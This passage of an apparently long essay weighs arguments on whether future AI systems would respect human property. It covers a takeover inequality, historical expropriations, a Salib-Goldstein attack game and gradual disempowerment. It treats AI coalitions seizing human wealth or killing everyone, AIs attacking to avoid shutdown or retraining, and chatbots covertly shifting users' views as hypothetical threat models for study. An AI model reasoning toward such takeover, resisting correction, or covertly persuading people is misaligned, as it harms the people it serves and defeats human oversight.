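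Assadi also argues that respect for property does not come from a human instinct that AIs might lack. Hunter-gatherers expect a good hunter to share the kill, and they may ridicule, shun or even murder one who refuses. Large societies adopted stronger property rights because those rights were useful. This makes it more plausible that AIs would adopt them too, but AIs might stop respecting human property if respecting it no longer served a purpose.

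### A condition for taking

A simple inequality makes the disagreement more precise. Suppose a coalition of AIs is strong enough to take everything humans own, and let

- G be the value of what humans own,
- C be the cost of the conflict, including damage and lost trade,
- W be the coalition's own wealth, and
- q be the added risk that the coalition later loses that wealth because it has shown that owners can be robbed.

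The coalition gains by taking if G > C + qW.

Suppose humans own 5% of the world's wealth, the coalition owns 60% and other AIs own the rest. If the coalition is so much stronger than humans that C is close to zero, it breaks even when q is 5/60, or about 8.3%. With an added risk of 10%, it would expect to lose 6% of the world's wealth to gain 5%, so it would leave humans alone. With an added risk of 2%, it would expect to lose only 1.2%, so it would take everything humans own. Nobody has a way to measure q, and much of the argument between Assadi and the critics is in effect about its size.

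Being relatively poor would protect humans, as long as AIs care only about wealth. If humans owned 0.5% instead of 5%, an added risk of just under 1% would be enough to deter the same coalition.

The members of a coalition may also face different risks. Suppose its strongest members own 40 and face an added risk of 2%, so they expect to lose 0.8. Its weaker members own 20 and face an added risk of 20%, so they expect to lose 4. If the coalition divides the 5 in proportion to wealth, the weaker members get less than 2 and should refuse to join. The stronger members could offer them 4.1 and keep 0.9, leaving both groups slightly better off. But the weaker members would have to trust a promise from partners who were about to break the law protecting humans.

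### Whether an AI would expect to be next

Filan's main objection is that AIs could limit property rights to those who are still useful. AIs that still produce something have a reason to respect one another's property, and they could take the property of humans, who produce nothing, without threatening anyone who works.

Assadi answered with three grades of AI, from the weakest (A) to the strongest (C). The A systems have jobs today, but as AI improves they will eventually have savings and no work, like the humans. A rule that takes everything from owners who don't work would hurt any AI in that position. This argument assumes that AI keeps improving after humans are obsolete, which Filan found plausible. He also wondered about a final generation of AIs that nobody could improve on. Assadi thought that even those might be displaced, because the best kind of company changes with fashion and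 social conditions, but he called this argument very speculative.

AIs might instead avoid obsolescence by upgrading themselves. Assadi asked why humans could not do the same, perhaps as digital copies of their brains. Filan replied that designers can build AIs to be easy to upgrade, but evolution did not design brains that way. This seems to us a real weakness in the argument, because an AI that expects to stay useful through upgrades has little to fear from a rule against idle owners. The same is true of an AI that cares only about its goals and is happy to hand its wealth to a successor that shares them.

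Fear might still restrain the strongest AIs indirectly. Filan imagined a permanent elite that makes up 60% of the workforce, with weaker AIs as the other 40% and humans doing nothing. If the elite robbed the humans, Assadi argued, the weaker AIs might strike or demand higher wages. In the inequality, this raises C instead of q. Filan objected that the elite could kill the weaker AIs too and run copies of itself on their computers, which no human conqueror could do. Assadi had two answers:

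- Computers are easier to wreck than land, so the weaker AIs could destroy their own and leave nothing to steal.
- The economy may always need small, cheap models for simple, repetitive work, in which case the elite would have to replace any that it killed.

Filan thought that owners would guard computers better as they became more valuable, and Assadi agreed that the question was open.

Even if taking human property is a bad bet for every AI, one of them might try it. Filan worried that each AI might have, say, a 0.5% chance of seizing some property, and that the first seizure would make the next more likely. With 100 independent AIs, the chance that at least one tries is about 39%. An attempt can fail, and Assadi suggested that other AIs might police such attempts to protect the whole system.

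### Rules that AIs might prefer

AIs can abandon existing property law only if enough of them expect the others to switch to the same new rule. A focal point, or Schelling point, is an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it. For example, two friends who lose each other in a strange city might both go to the main railway station. Assadi considers three rules that could replace existing law: property for a single AI, property for the AIs that are best at coordinating, and property for AIs only.

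Foom would end with a single AI holding the property. An AI that can do everything it needs by itself has no partners who would be frightened if it took human property, and Assadi accepts that the argument fails in that case. Assadi thinks foom is unlikely, partly because he doubts there will be a runaway explosion of AI research and partly because AI abilities are so uneven. In January 2026, leading models could solve olympiad mathematics problems but struggled to book a flight. Assadi therefore expects a long period in which AIs work alongside humans and come to depend on human institutions. But uneven abilities are better evidence of a gradual start than of a long period of cooperation, because AIs can catch up quickly at their weakest tasks.

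**Property for the best coordinators** is the rule that Filan and Assadi discussed longest. If AIs could coordinate perfectly, they would not need property law to keep the peace among themselves. Assadi doubts that intelligence alone would make perfect coordination possible. Even fully rational AIs, like states, could hide information from each other and could not be sure that promises would be kept. They could show each other their code, but neural networks are hard to understand even from the inside. If they jointly built a robot to enforce a treaty, one side could hide a back door in it.

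AIs might still coordinate so much better than humans that dealing with humans would not be worth the trouble, just as people don't bother to trade with ants. Assadi borrowed Grace's answer that people don't trade with ants mainly because they cannot communicate with them. Ants could do valuable work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, if they understood an offer. Filan suspected that humans might seem just as limited to an AI that used economic institutions humans could not understand. Assadi compared this to a man selling ice cream on the beach who could not explain how Amazon works. Amazon does not rob him, and both are subject to the same property law.

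The comparison leaves out the state. If Amazon robbed the ice cream seller, it would face courts and police more powerful than itself, whereas a dominant coalition of AIs would face nobody stronger. The comparison does show that two parties can share simple rules even when only one of them understands the more complicated ones.

Filan then noted that people kill animals even though animals seem to understand a wish not to die. Assadi replied that animals do not follow a rule against killing among themselves, and that most people have never considered that future AIs might treat them as they treat pigs, whereas AIs will know that stronger AIs are coming. But Filan's impression was that most people who work on AI risk still eat meat, though they have had every chance to consider this possibility. This is informal evidence, but it counts against the idea that the strong will hold back for fear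 of being treated the same way later.

Filan also argued that humans have probably not made every big leap in coordination yet. Language was one, and running accurate simulations of a possible partner might be another. Assadi found this reasonable but replied that some AIs might miss the next leap too, and would then have the same reason as humans to fear a rule against those left behind. Humans might also upgrade themselves enough to join in.

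**Property for AIs only** would need a clear line between humans and AIs, but no special skill at coordination. Grace considers such a line the main danger. If everyone can see the line, AIs can join an attack because they expect the others to join, and they don't need a conspiracy that someone could expose. A clear line also lowers q, because if no other division is as obvious, robbing humans looks like a special case and the AIs have less reason to fear that one of their own groups will be next.

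Assadi replies that most natural divisions do not lead to war, and that mixed alliances of humans and AIs against other mixed alliances are just as natural. Assadi thinks denying AIs any rights would make the division between humans and AIs more prominent, as slavery did between slaves and free people. In 1804, for example, after Haiti's slave revolt, its ruler Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the French who remained there. Grace suggests blurring the division with many kinds of robots and human-machine combinations, and with trade and friendship between humans and AIs. She also warns against giving humans and AIs separate laws.

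Whether AIs would fear being robbed next depends on how they classify humans. If they think of humans as the first of many generations of owners to become obsolete, each AI generation can expect the same treatment later. But if they think of humans as a different kind of thing, they can rob humans and still trust one another. Shared laws might encourage the first view, though the biological difference between humans and AIs would remain.

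### Trade between humans and AIs

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the lawyer Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein also think that legal rights for AIs would protect humans, but for a different reason. They model a game with two players, "humans" and "AIs". The AIs' goals conflict with the humans' goals, and the AIs are strong enough to fight but not sure to win. Each side can either attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. For humans, shutting an AI down or retraining it counts as an attack.

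| | Humans attack | Humans ignore AIs |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore humans** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 if they fight back and nothing if they don't. If humans leave them alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. Humans face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each. Salib and Goldstein think today's law makes this outcome likely, because an AI is its owner's property and the owner may delete it at any time.

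A right not to be deleted would help only in some versions of the game. In the paper's example, it raises an obedient AI's payoff to 1,500 and leaves humans with 3,500, which is enough to prevent a fight. But if a surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such transfer would work. Humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AIs, leaving themselves with less than the 3,000 they could get by ignoring the AIs.

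Trade avoids this problem because it creates new value. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue. A contract never to attack would be worthless, since the winner of a war would have no court to answer to. But courts could enforce small deals, such as an AI's promise to design a vaccine in return for computing power. In the model, each deal is worth 3 to each side, and the two sides can keep making deals until one attacks. After 1,667 deals, each has earned 5,001, slightly more than a successful surprise attack would bring.

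Salib and Goldstein describe the numbers as schematic, but two features of the model limit the protection it offers. The first is that it treats a deal in the distant future as worth as much as a deal today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting later deals would generally just mean that more of them were needed. But if each deal is worth a fraction d less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3/d, which exceeds 5,000 only if d is below 0.06%. That allows a discount of about 20% a year if there is one deal a day, but almost no discount if there is one deal a year.

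The other is trust, because in this model mutual attack remains an equilibrium even after contracts make peace possible. A side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by trading. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side, or 2,000 deals, trading is the better choice only if a side puts the chance of an attack below 50%. If it is worth 5,001, the chance has to be below about 0.1%.

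Some evidence from human conflicts suggests that trade reduces conflict. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious violence today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other. They also cite a randomised trial in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. However, both sides in these studies were human and had something to sell.

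AIs could buy land and other resources from humans for a while, but once those had changed hands, peace would depend on human labour still being worth buying. Salib and Goldstein argue that it could be, even if AIs were better at every job, because of comparative advantage. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in lost fees. She pays an accountant $300 instead, even though the accountant takes an hour. An AI short of computer chips might likewise pay people to maintain its machines so that it could use its chips for something more valuable.

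The exception is an AI short of something its human workers also need. If the AI is short of energy, feeding and housing a person uses energy that it could use to do the same work better. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

Assadi's argument does not depend on human labour being worth anything. People could do no work and live entirely on rents and dividends, because AIs would trade with one another and protect human property to keep their own secure. This requires many AIs that fear one another, while Salib and Goldstein treat all AIs as a single player. The two arguments therefore fail in different circumstances. AIs that fully trusted one another might still spare humans if they needed human work, and humans whose work was worthless might be spared if the AIs feared one another.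 If the AIs trusted one another and human labour was worthless, neither argument would apply.

### What happened when stronger groups took property

Assadi uses four historical cases to argue that taking everything is usually a mistake. The cases give the argument less support than it needs, and Assadi, who is not a historian, tells some of them from memory in the interview.

The first is War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921. The government nationalised industry without paying the owners, requisitioned grain from peasants and banned most private trade. In the interview with Filan, Assadi said that industrial output fell by 80%, urban wages by about two-thirds, the grain harvest by 40% and the population of Moscow and Petrograd by almost 60%. Assadi gave no source for these figures, and they do not separate the effects of the policy from those of the civil war. Russia had just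 lost a world war, its enemies were blockading it, and the fighting cut its cities off from much of their coal, oil and grain. Production recovered after Lenin allowed private trade again in 1921, but most of the fighting had also ended by then.

Requisitioning gave peasants an obvious reason to sow less, so it probably made the collapse worse. But the Bolsheviks took property from people whose work fed and supplied the country, whereas AIs that robbed humans would not need their victims' work. War Communism is therefore evidence that attacking property in general is ruinous, but not that robbing one idle group would be.

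The removal of the Cherokee is a closer parallel, and it counts against Assadi's conclusion. In Assadi's account, President Thomas Jefferson wanted Native American tribes to take up modern farming, which might need only a tenth of their land, and to give up the rest in partly forced sales. The Cherokee took up modern farming and set up a government modelled on the American one, but Andrew Jackson's administration drove them out anyway. Assadi considers the removal unjust and also irrational, because tribes further west learned that they could not trust American treaties and fought harder.

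Those later wars harmed the United States, but it is much less clear that the removal left it worse off overall. The country gained a large area of good farmland, and white Americans did not stop investing for fear that they would be next. The Cherokee had treaties with the United States and access to its courts. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their land, but the removal went ahead anyway. The majority could treat the robbery as a special case because there was a line between white citizens and Native Americans. Grace fears that a clear line between humans and AIs would have the same effect.

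Assadi finds the case of Tasmania most worrying. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost much of its technology. In the nineteenth century, British colonists took the whole island, killed many of its people and sent most of the survivors to a settlement on Flinders Island, where many more died. Descendants of Tasmanian women and seal hunters are still alive. Assadi argues that humans would be safer than the Tasmanians because AIs will start out much closer to humans in ability and will share a legal system with them.

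Assadi also writes that negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities who could make a deal, but this is too strong. In the early 1830s the colonial government sent George Augustus Robinson to talk to the remaining groups, and he persuaded most of them to leave their land. The colonists could negotiate, but nobody could force them to keep a bargain.

British India is Assadi's best example of restraint. Some royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule, and Hyderabad's rulers lost theirs only in 1948, after the British had left. The British seem to have held back partly because annexing some states made other rulers fear they would be next. In the 1840s and 1850s they annexed several states, some because a ruler had died without a natural heir. After the great rebellion of 1857, which had many causes, they gave up that policy and promised to respect the remaining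 princes' rights.

However, the Indian princes were useful to the British because they governed large territories and kept order there. In Assadi's example of China, the Mongols are said to have planned to kill the population and turn the country into pasture, until the adviser Yelü Chucai convinced them that they would gain more by taxing the people. In both cases the conquerors needed the people they had conquered. Settlers in America and Tasmania mostly wanted land, and they took it. Four or five cases are too few to establish a rule, but these fit Salib and Goldstein's emphasis on useful labour better than Assadi's claim that idle owners would be safe.

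### Taking part instead of everything

Assadi puts the chance of human extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10% if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they do not. These were rough guesses in conversation, and much of the risk came from the possibility that a single AI, or a closely coordinated group, would quickly outgrow the rest of the world. The estimates don't include smaller losses, though Assadi expects wars and revolutions to continue in a world of AIs and some people to lose their property in them.

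Partial taking may also be harder to deter, because it looks more like ordinary politics. Suppose the coalition in the earlier example passes a tax that takes a fifth of what humans own, and that this fifth is worth 1 to the coalition. Governments tax people all the time, so the tax might add only half a percentage point to the coalition's own risk, an expected loss of 0.3. The coalition would gain, even if it repeated the tax four more times and left humans with about a third of their original holdings.

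## How humans could keep their property and still lose influence

Even if nobody took human property, either by force or through a tax aimed at humans, owners could still lose most of their influence. The rest of the economy could outgrow their holdings, governments and firms could stop needing the owners, and AIs could persuade them to give up their money or change their opinions. Property rights would still hold, so this would not be collapse in Hanson's sense. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that such a loss of influence could become permanent even if no AI seized power and each AI did what its user asked.

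### Wealth and share of wealth

If human holdings grow by 5% a year while the economy grows by 30%, then after 20 years the holdings are about 2.7 times as large and the economy is about 190 times as large. The owners are much richer, but their share of the total has fallen to about 1.4% of what it was. Wei Dai's *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* describes this outcome in its third reason.

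Absolute wealth determines how well people live when the things they want are easy to make more of. Someone whose holdings have grown 2.7 times can buy more food, medicine and entertainment, no matter how much anyone else owns. People's share of total wealth matters for things that nobody can make more of, because buyers have to outbid each other. A pensioner in a booming city may be able to afford a better television every year but be less and less able to afford a flat. If the price of land rose in line with the economy in the example, savings that would once have bought an acre would buy less than 60 square metres.

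Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment: people stay rich but direct less and less of what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AIs outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because suppliers stop making goods for so few customers. Relative disempowerment could turn into absolute disempowerment. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Rob Wiblin in a 2025 interview that there might be a long, comfortable period before the machine economy had doubled enough times to make some basic resource scarce again. He also conceded that he had no conclusive argument against humans collecting "some small rent forever".

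People who want only a comfortable life can ignore their falling share until that scarcity arrives, but those who care what happens to the rest of the universe have reason to worry sooner, unless they expect AIs to use it well. Wei Dai thought it somewhat plausible that AIs would turn out more moral than humans without special effort, but didn't think it reasonable to expect this by default.

### Why owners might fall behind

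Human holdings would keep pace if people owned the whole economy, including the AIs. Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, argues that this would be hard to maintain, and compares humans with the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, yet within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players, in many countries without violence. Millidge gives several reasons why owners lose ground when an economy changes quickly:

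- The most valuable kind of capital changes. Factories earned far more than farmland, and computing power or AI systems may earn far more than today's assets.
- Investors cannot buy a piece of everything. Much of the growth comes from new firms, which may need little outside money and are not in any index fund.
- Nobody knows in advance how much a new business will be worth, so its founders usually keep some of the gains that investors would have liked to capture.
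- Managers know far more about a business than its shareholders do, so owning a firm may bring little control over it.

Millidge adds that even if only 1% of new value leaks to newcomers each time, the original owners' share will eventually shrink towards zero. This is true, but the speed of the decline depends heavily on the size of the leak. Suppose a fraction ℓ of all new wealth goes to newcomers, and existing owners divide the rest in proportion to what they hold. When the economy has grown by a factor of G, the original owners' wealth has grown by a factor of G^(1 − ℓ), and their share has fallen to G^(−ℓ) of its initial value. With the 190-fold growth of the earlier example, the results are as follows.

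| New wealth that goes to newcomers | Original owners' remaining share | Growth in their wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 180 times |
| 10% | 59% | 112 times |
| 50% | 7% | 14 times |
| 81% | 1.4% | 2.7 times |

With a 1% leak, the economy would have to double a hundred times before the original owners lost half their share. Millidge thinks incumbents have probably captured less than half of new value in the past, which would put the leak at 50% or more.

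But the newcomers of the Industrial Revolution were people, so humanity's share of the economy did not fall when the aristocrats' share did. It would fall this time only if the newcomers were AIs that owned property, or that controlled property people owned in name. Millidge would therefore prevent AIs from gaining the ability to copy themselves, trade and support themselves independently, and thinks companies have little commercial reason to build such systems anyway. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi instead wants AIs to own property so that they have a reason not to take ours by force, but the same rights would let AIs lawfully accumulate most of the world's wealth.

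### Who would own the galaxies

Even if humans as a group keep all property and AIs own none, most people could end up with almost nothing. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predict this kind of inequality in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). They explain that capital and labour have so far complemented each other. Extra hammers are worth little without extra hands to use them, so when the rich accumulate capital, their returns fall and wages rise. Once robots can supply the hands, this correction stops. The share of income going to owners of capital, historically 20 to 40% in rich countries, would then approach 100%.

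Most people own little of the capital that an automated economy would use. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42% owned no stocks in 2022. The poorest half hold about half of their wealth in real estate, usually their own homes, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to an automated economy. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, and the highest national figure on record is 0.63. Trammell and Patel suggest that it might settle at about 0.95 after full automation if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, and go higher if the rich continued to save at a higher rate and earn higher returns.

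In Patel's summary of the forecast, the heirs of today's shrewdest and most patient AI investors would end up owning every galaxy. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* had already discussed a similar forecast and doubted that it would matter much to most people. The world has about 3,000 billionaires and our galaxy alone has 400 billion stars, or more than 130 million for each billionaire. Billionaires who wanted inhabited worlds would need settlers, and might have to compete for them by offering good living conditions. According to the essay, it is also fairly likely that voters would tax fortunes until they evened out, since people who tolerate billionaires for the sake of growth may not tolerate immortal ones who do no work.

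In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) offer a different reason not to fear early claims on space. Rockefeller and Carnegie once dominated oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Trade moves resources to whoever can use them best, inventors find substitutes, and governments can break up monopolies. But trade alone does not make wealth more equal, because a person who sells a star receives its price. Trammell and Patel also think new fortunes would largely stop displacing old ones, because the entrepreneurs would be AIs owned by people who were already rich.

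It is also unclear what owning a galaxy would mean. Light from Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, takes about 2.5 million years to reach us, so an owner on Earth could not supervise anything there. The owner would have to send AIs to enforce the claim for longer than our species has existed. The claim would be worth something only if those AIs' goals never drifted, so property rights at that distance would depend almost entirely on alignment.

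### Governments and firms that stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people to function, which limits how badly they can treat people. In the United States, pay for work makes up about 60% of national output and consumer spending about 70%, so the economy mostly consists of people producing things for other people. If AI does the work, people no longer earn the wages that pay for this spending. Competition pushes firms to make the change, since a firm that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that leaves decisions to faster machines.

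States depend on their citizens in three main ways, and AI could weaken all of them:

- **Taxes.** A government that lives on citizens' earnings needs them to be healthy, educated and willing to pay. One that taxes AI profits needs this less. Kulveit and colleagues compare it with "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and tend to be less answerable to their people.
- **Security.** Soldiers and police can refuse orders, and a government that harms too many of their relatives risks a coup. Machines could make up the forces and detect unrest before it spreads.
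- **Law.** Officials and judges now apply rules with human discretion. AI systems could come to draft and interpret laws that few people understand.

Duvenaud told Wiblin that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He expects that if 30 or 40% of people were out of work and free to protest all day, their government would restrict their freedoms to keep order, and it would no longer need them to move about freely for their jobs. If people lived on a fixed pot of public money, each group would gain by arguing that other groups deserved less.

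Owners could lose out under such a government without anyone breaking the law. Suppose everyone pays a fixed tax of 1% a year on land, and a family has $1 million in savings and a plot worth $100,000. If land prices grow with the economy in the earlier example and savings grow by 5% a year, then after 20 years the land is worth $19 million and the savings are worth $2.65 million. The annual tax is now $190,000, but the savings earn only about $133,000 a year. The family will eventually have to sell the plot, and although it will get a lot of money, anywhere else it might want to live will have become just as expensive.

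A government that needed the family's vote might exempt family homes, but one that depended on AI companies would have less reason to. *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain* describes a similar scenario in which some nobles make the laws so complex that others lose their position "by due process rather than violence".

The evidence for this mechanism is mostly historical and indirect. The history of oil states suggests that governments respond less to their people when they need them less, but no government has yet been able to do without human workers, soldiers and officials altogether.

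### Whether AIs could talk owners out of their wealth

Wei Dai's fourth reason for urgency was that secure property does not protect its owner's mind. A person could be talked into signing away a fortune, or could keep it but come to want whatever the AI wants, and in neither case would anything have been stolen.

Two experiments from 2026 measured how persuasive current AI systems are. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with an AI or a human, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for cash prizes. The debaters shifted people's ratings by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. The AI also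 beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

The AI was even further ahead when real money was involved. After a chat, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Much of the AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive whether or not the claims were true, and participants could rarely tell true claims from false ones.

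The AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and its effect on a new decision to donate was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This fading would help protect a person's vote or values, since a persuader would have to keep trying. It would protect wealth less, because a gift remains valid after the giver changes their mind.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in everyday use by giving 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot. For one group, the chatbot secretly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant shift. In a hypothetical vote on basic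 income, the effect was about 1 percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

The covert attempt had a weak effect largely because it had few chances to work. Even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to encourage economic discussion, the chatbot never mentioned basic income to 40% of the group. The result is therefore less reassuring about an AI that manages someone's investments, where money comes up in every conversation, than about a chatbot that people use for recipes and travel plans. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times as much as in the main covert test, and more than half of the effect remained three weeks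 later.

Neither experiment comes close to testing Wei Dai's fear. Participants in both were paid, the donations came out of a £1 bonus, and none of the models was superintelligent. Giving away 21 pence more of a bonus is little evidence of what people would do with their life savings. Hanson replies, in Overcoming Bias' *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, that people would have AI advisers of their own. A loyal adviser could check claims as fast as a persuader made them, which would help if the persuader's advantage comes from the volume of its claims. But the adviser would also have more opportunities than any other AI to mislead its owner.

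### The comparison with retirees

Hanson's comparison of humans with retirees implies that people can live well without ruling. In the same Overcoming Bias post, he adds that people don't seem much worse off for having handed many roles to firms and governments over the last few centuries.

The comparison is persuasive about absolute wealth. In the example of 5% and 30% growth, even 1% of the later economy would be nearly twice the size of the entire original economy. Hanson doubts that human control over what the future is like is worth seeking, so he does not intend the comparison to reassure people who want that control.

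Two differences make the comparison with retirees less reassuring. First, retirees have political power. They vote, their children vote, and workers who expect to grow old have a selfish reason to protect pensions. Humans might still vote in an AI economy, but most AIs would not expect to become human, so they would lack that selfish reason to protect them. Second, retirees live through much less change. An economy that grows by 3% a year does not double during a 20-year retirement, whereas one that grows by 30% a year doubles more than seven times. With each doubling, prices and tax rules could again change in ways that hurt people whose incomes grow more slowly.

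Retirees depend on other people to run the firms they own, as humans would depend on AIs. Hanson points out that a taxi company would quickly notice if its scheduling AI stopped sending cars to the right places, and could replace it. He accepts that the case is harder when the AI runs the whole company and stops responding to investors, who could perhaps do little more than cut off some of the company's outside supplies.

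### Whether markets and democracy would correct the trend

Goldstein and Salib give the most detailed reply to the gradual disempowerment argument. They compare its supporters with Marx, who saw that industrial capitalism could push down wages and concentrate power but wrongly predicted a crisis. Markets created jobs that nobody could have foreseen, and voters created the welfare state. Goldstein and Salib expect voters to respond to AI in the same way, because a majority that has lost its wages will demand redistribution. If people receive enough of the proceeds, they will remain the economy's main customers, so firms will go on producing what they want.

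To preserve people's share of income, public payments would have to grow as fast as the economy. Suppose these payments are people's only income and start at 70% of all income. If legislators raise them by 5% a year while the economy grows by 30% a year, people would receive about 1% of all income after 20 years. Legislators could prevent this by fixing the payments as a percentage of output, but people would then depend entirely on the state keeping its promise. Kulveit and colleagues object that this kind of redistribution gives the state economic leverage over its citizens while they are losing their economic leverage over the state.

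Goldstein and Salib answer that the comparison with oil states is mistaken. The original theory of rentier states concerned money that comes from abroad and that a government needs very few citizens to collect. A government that taxed AI would depend on the citizens who owned the AIs. If those owners refused to pay or threatened to shut down production, the government would lose revenue, as it does when workers strike.

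The strike comparison is the weakest part of the reply. A government cannot easily replace the care that striking nurses provide, but if the owners of a data centre refuse to pay tax, it can seize the data centre and keep the machines running. Goldstein and Salib themselves argue that if one private company owned all AI labour, voters could easily expropriate it, so its owners would gain little bargaining power by threatening to withhold taxes. People who own no AI would have nothing to withhold. The welfare state is also an imperfect precedent, because it developed when factories needed workers and armies needed soldiers.

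The argument from elections does not depend on whether voters have jobs. To stay in power, a democratic leader has to satisfy around half of the voters, which is too many to buy off one by one, so the cheapest way to win is to provide things that benefit everyone. Norway's government has large oil revenues and still answers to its people, although it also still needs their work.

But the argument assumes that elections continue to decide who governs. To explain why elites accept this, Goldstein and Salib use a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which the poor can threaten to revolt. The rich could promise to share more, but the poor would expect them to break the promise once the danger had passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise credible, because the vote is hard to take back. If machines do the work and staff the police and the army, people can neither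 strike effectively nor revolt, so rulers risk much less by making elections meaningless.

Goldstein and Salib think it is hard to say whether the threat of revolt would disappear. Cheap, powerful weapons might make ordinary citizens more dangerous to their rulers, and AI soldiers might have their own goals and demand a share of the wealth. Neither possibility is much comfort, because the first would make people's rights depend on their ability to cause mass destruction and the second would give the bargaining power to AIs.

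Goldstein and Salib also dispute that human labour would lose its value, since customers might prefer human services and AIs might have better uses for their time. If so, workers would keep some of their leverage. They are more worried about giving AIs the vote. Since AIs are cheap to copy, they could quickly outnumber human voters, and whoever bought the most computing power could in effect buy elections. Goldstein and Salib suggest capping AIs' combined share of the vote, limiting how fast they can reproduce, or denying the vote to AIs that only carry out their owners' wishes.

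## How the three motives overlap and who holds them

Hanson's poll allowed each respondent only one answer, but the three outcomes can happen together. An AI that seized the world could also have bad values and take everyone's property, and many people who fear foom probably imagine that. Since each outcome either happens or does not, there are eight combinations.

The table uses its terms broadly. "Values bad" means the values guiding the future are bad by today's standards, whether they drifted there over centuries or changed within a week when a new ruler took power. "Property fails" means humans lose most of what they own to expropriation. The last column divides 100 imaginary futures among the combinations, with numbers invented only to show how the outcomes overlap.

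| One AI takes over | Values bad | Property fails | Example | Futures in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Many AIs share an economy and a legal system with humans, who live well on their investments. | 51 |
| No | No | Yes | AIs seize human fortunes but use them to build a society that people today would admire. (Hard to make coherent) | 4 |
| No | Yes | No | Humans keep their houses and shares, while AI teachers and managers shape a society with no use for friendship or freedom. | 15 |
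| No | Yes | Yes | A coalition of AIs takes the land and uses it for things that nobody alive today would value. | 10 |
| Yes | No | No | One AI with good values rules the world and enforces existing property law. | 8 |
| Yes | No | Yes | One AI with good values abolishes private property and gives everyone a generous living. | 2 |
| Yes | Yes | No | One AI puts the rest of the galaxy to worthless uses but lets humans keep what they own. (Hard to make coherent) | 1 |
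| Yes | Yes | Yes | One AI kills everyone and uses everything they owned for its own ends. | 9 |

It is hard to imagine AIs that rob humans and still have good values, because robbing people is evidence of bad values. The combination is easier to imagine if the taking is gentle. For example, a government might confiscate the largest fortunes and pay everyone a pension, though many people would call that redistribution rather than a collapse of property rights.

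An all-powerful AI with bad values that respects human property is also a strange case. No one could punish it for theft, so it would have to care about property for its own sake. That could happen if its developers taught it to respect property but failed to teach it much else.

### Which motives depend on one another

In half of the table's foom futures, the AI has good values, so foom is not a catastrophe by itself. Anyone who treats foom as a reason for alarm is also assuming that the AI's values will probably be bad, and needs a separate argument for that.

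In *What are reasonable AI fears?*, Hanson describes the fear as resting on several such assumptions: an AI finds a far faster way to improve itself, becomes an agent with goals of its own, and changes those goals radically as it grows, while its owners fail to notice. He gives the whole scenario much less than a 1% chance. The change of goals seems unnecessary to us, because training could have given the AI the wrong goals from the start. Without that assumption, the scenario is somewhat more likely than Hanson's list suggests, but his doubts about the speed of improvement still apply.

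Owners protect one another's property because each fears being robbed next. Foom also removes those other owners, so humans would keep their holdings only if the single ruling AI wanted them to. *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* lists this as one of the main differences between foom and ordinary change. Someone who is sure foom is coming has little reason to study whether AIs would respect property law, since that would depend almost entirely on one AI's values.

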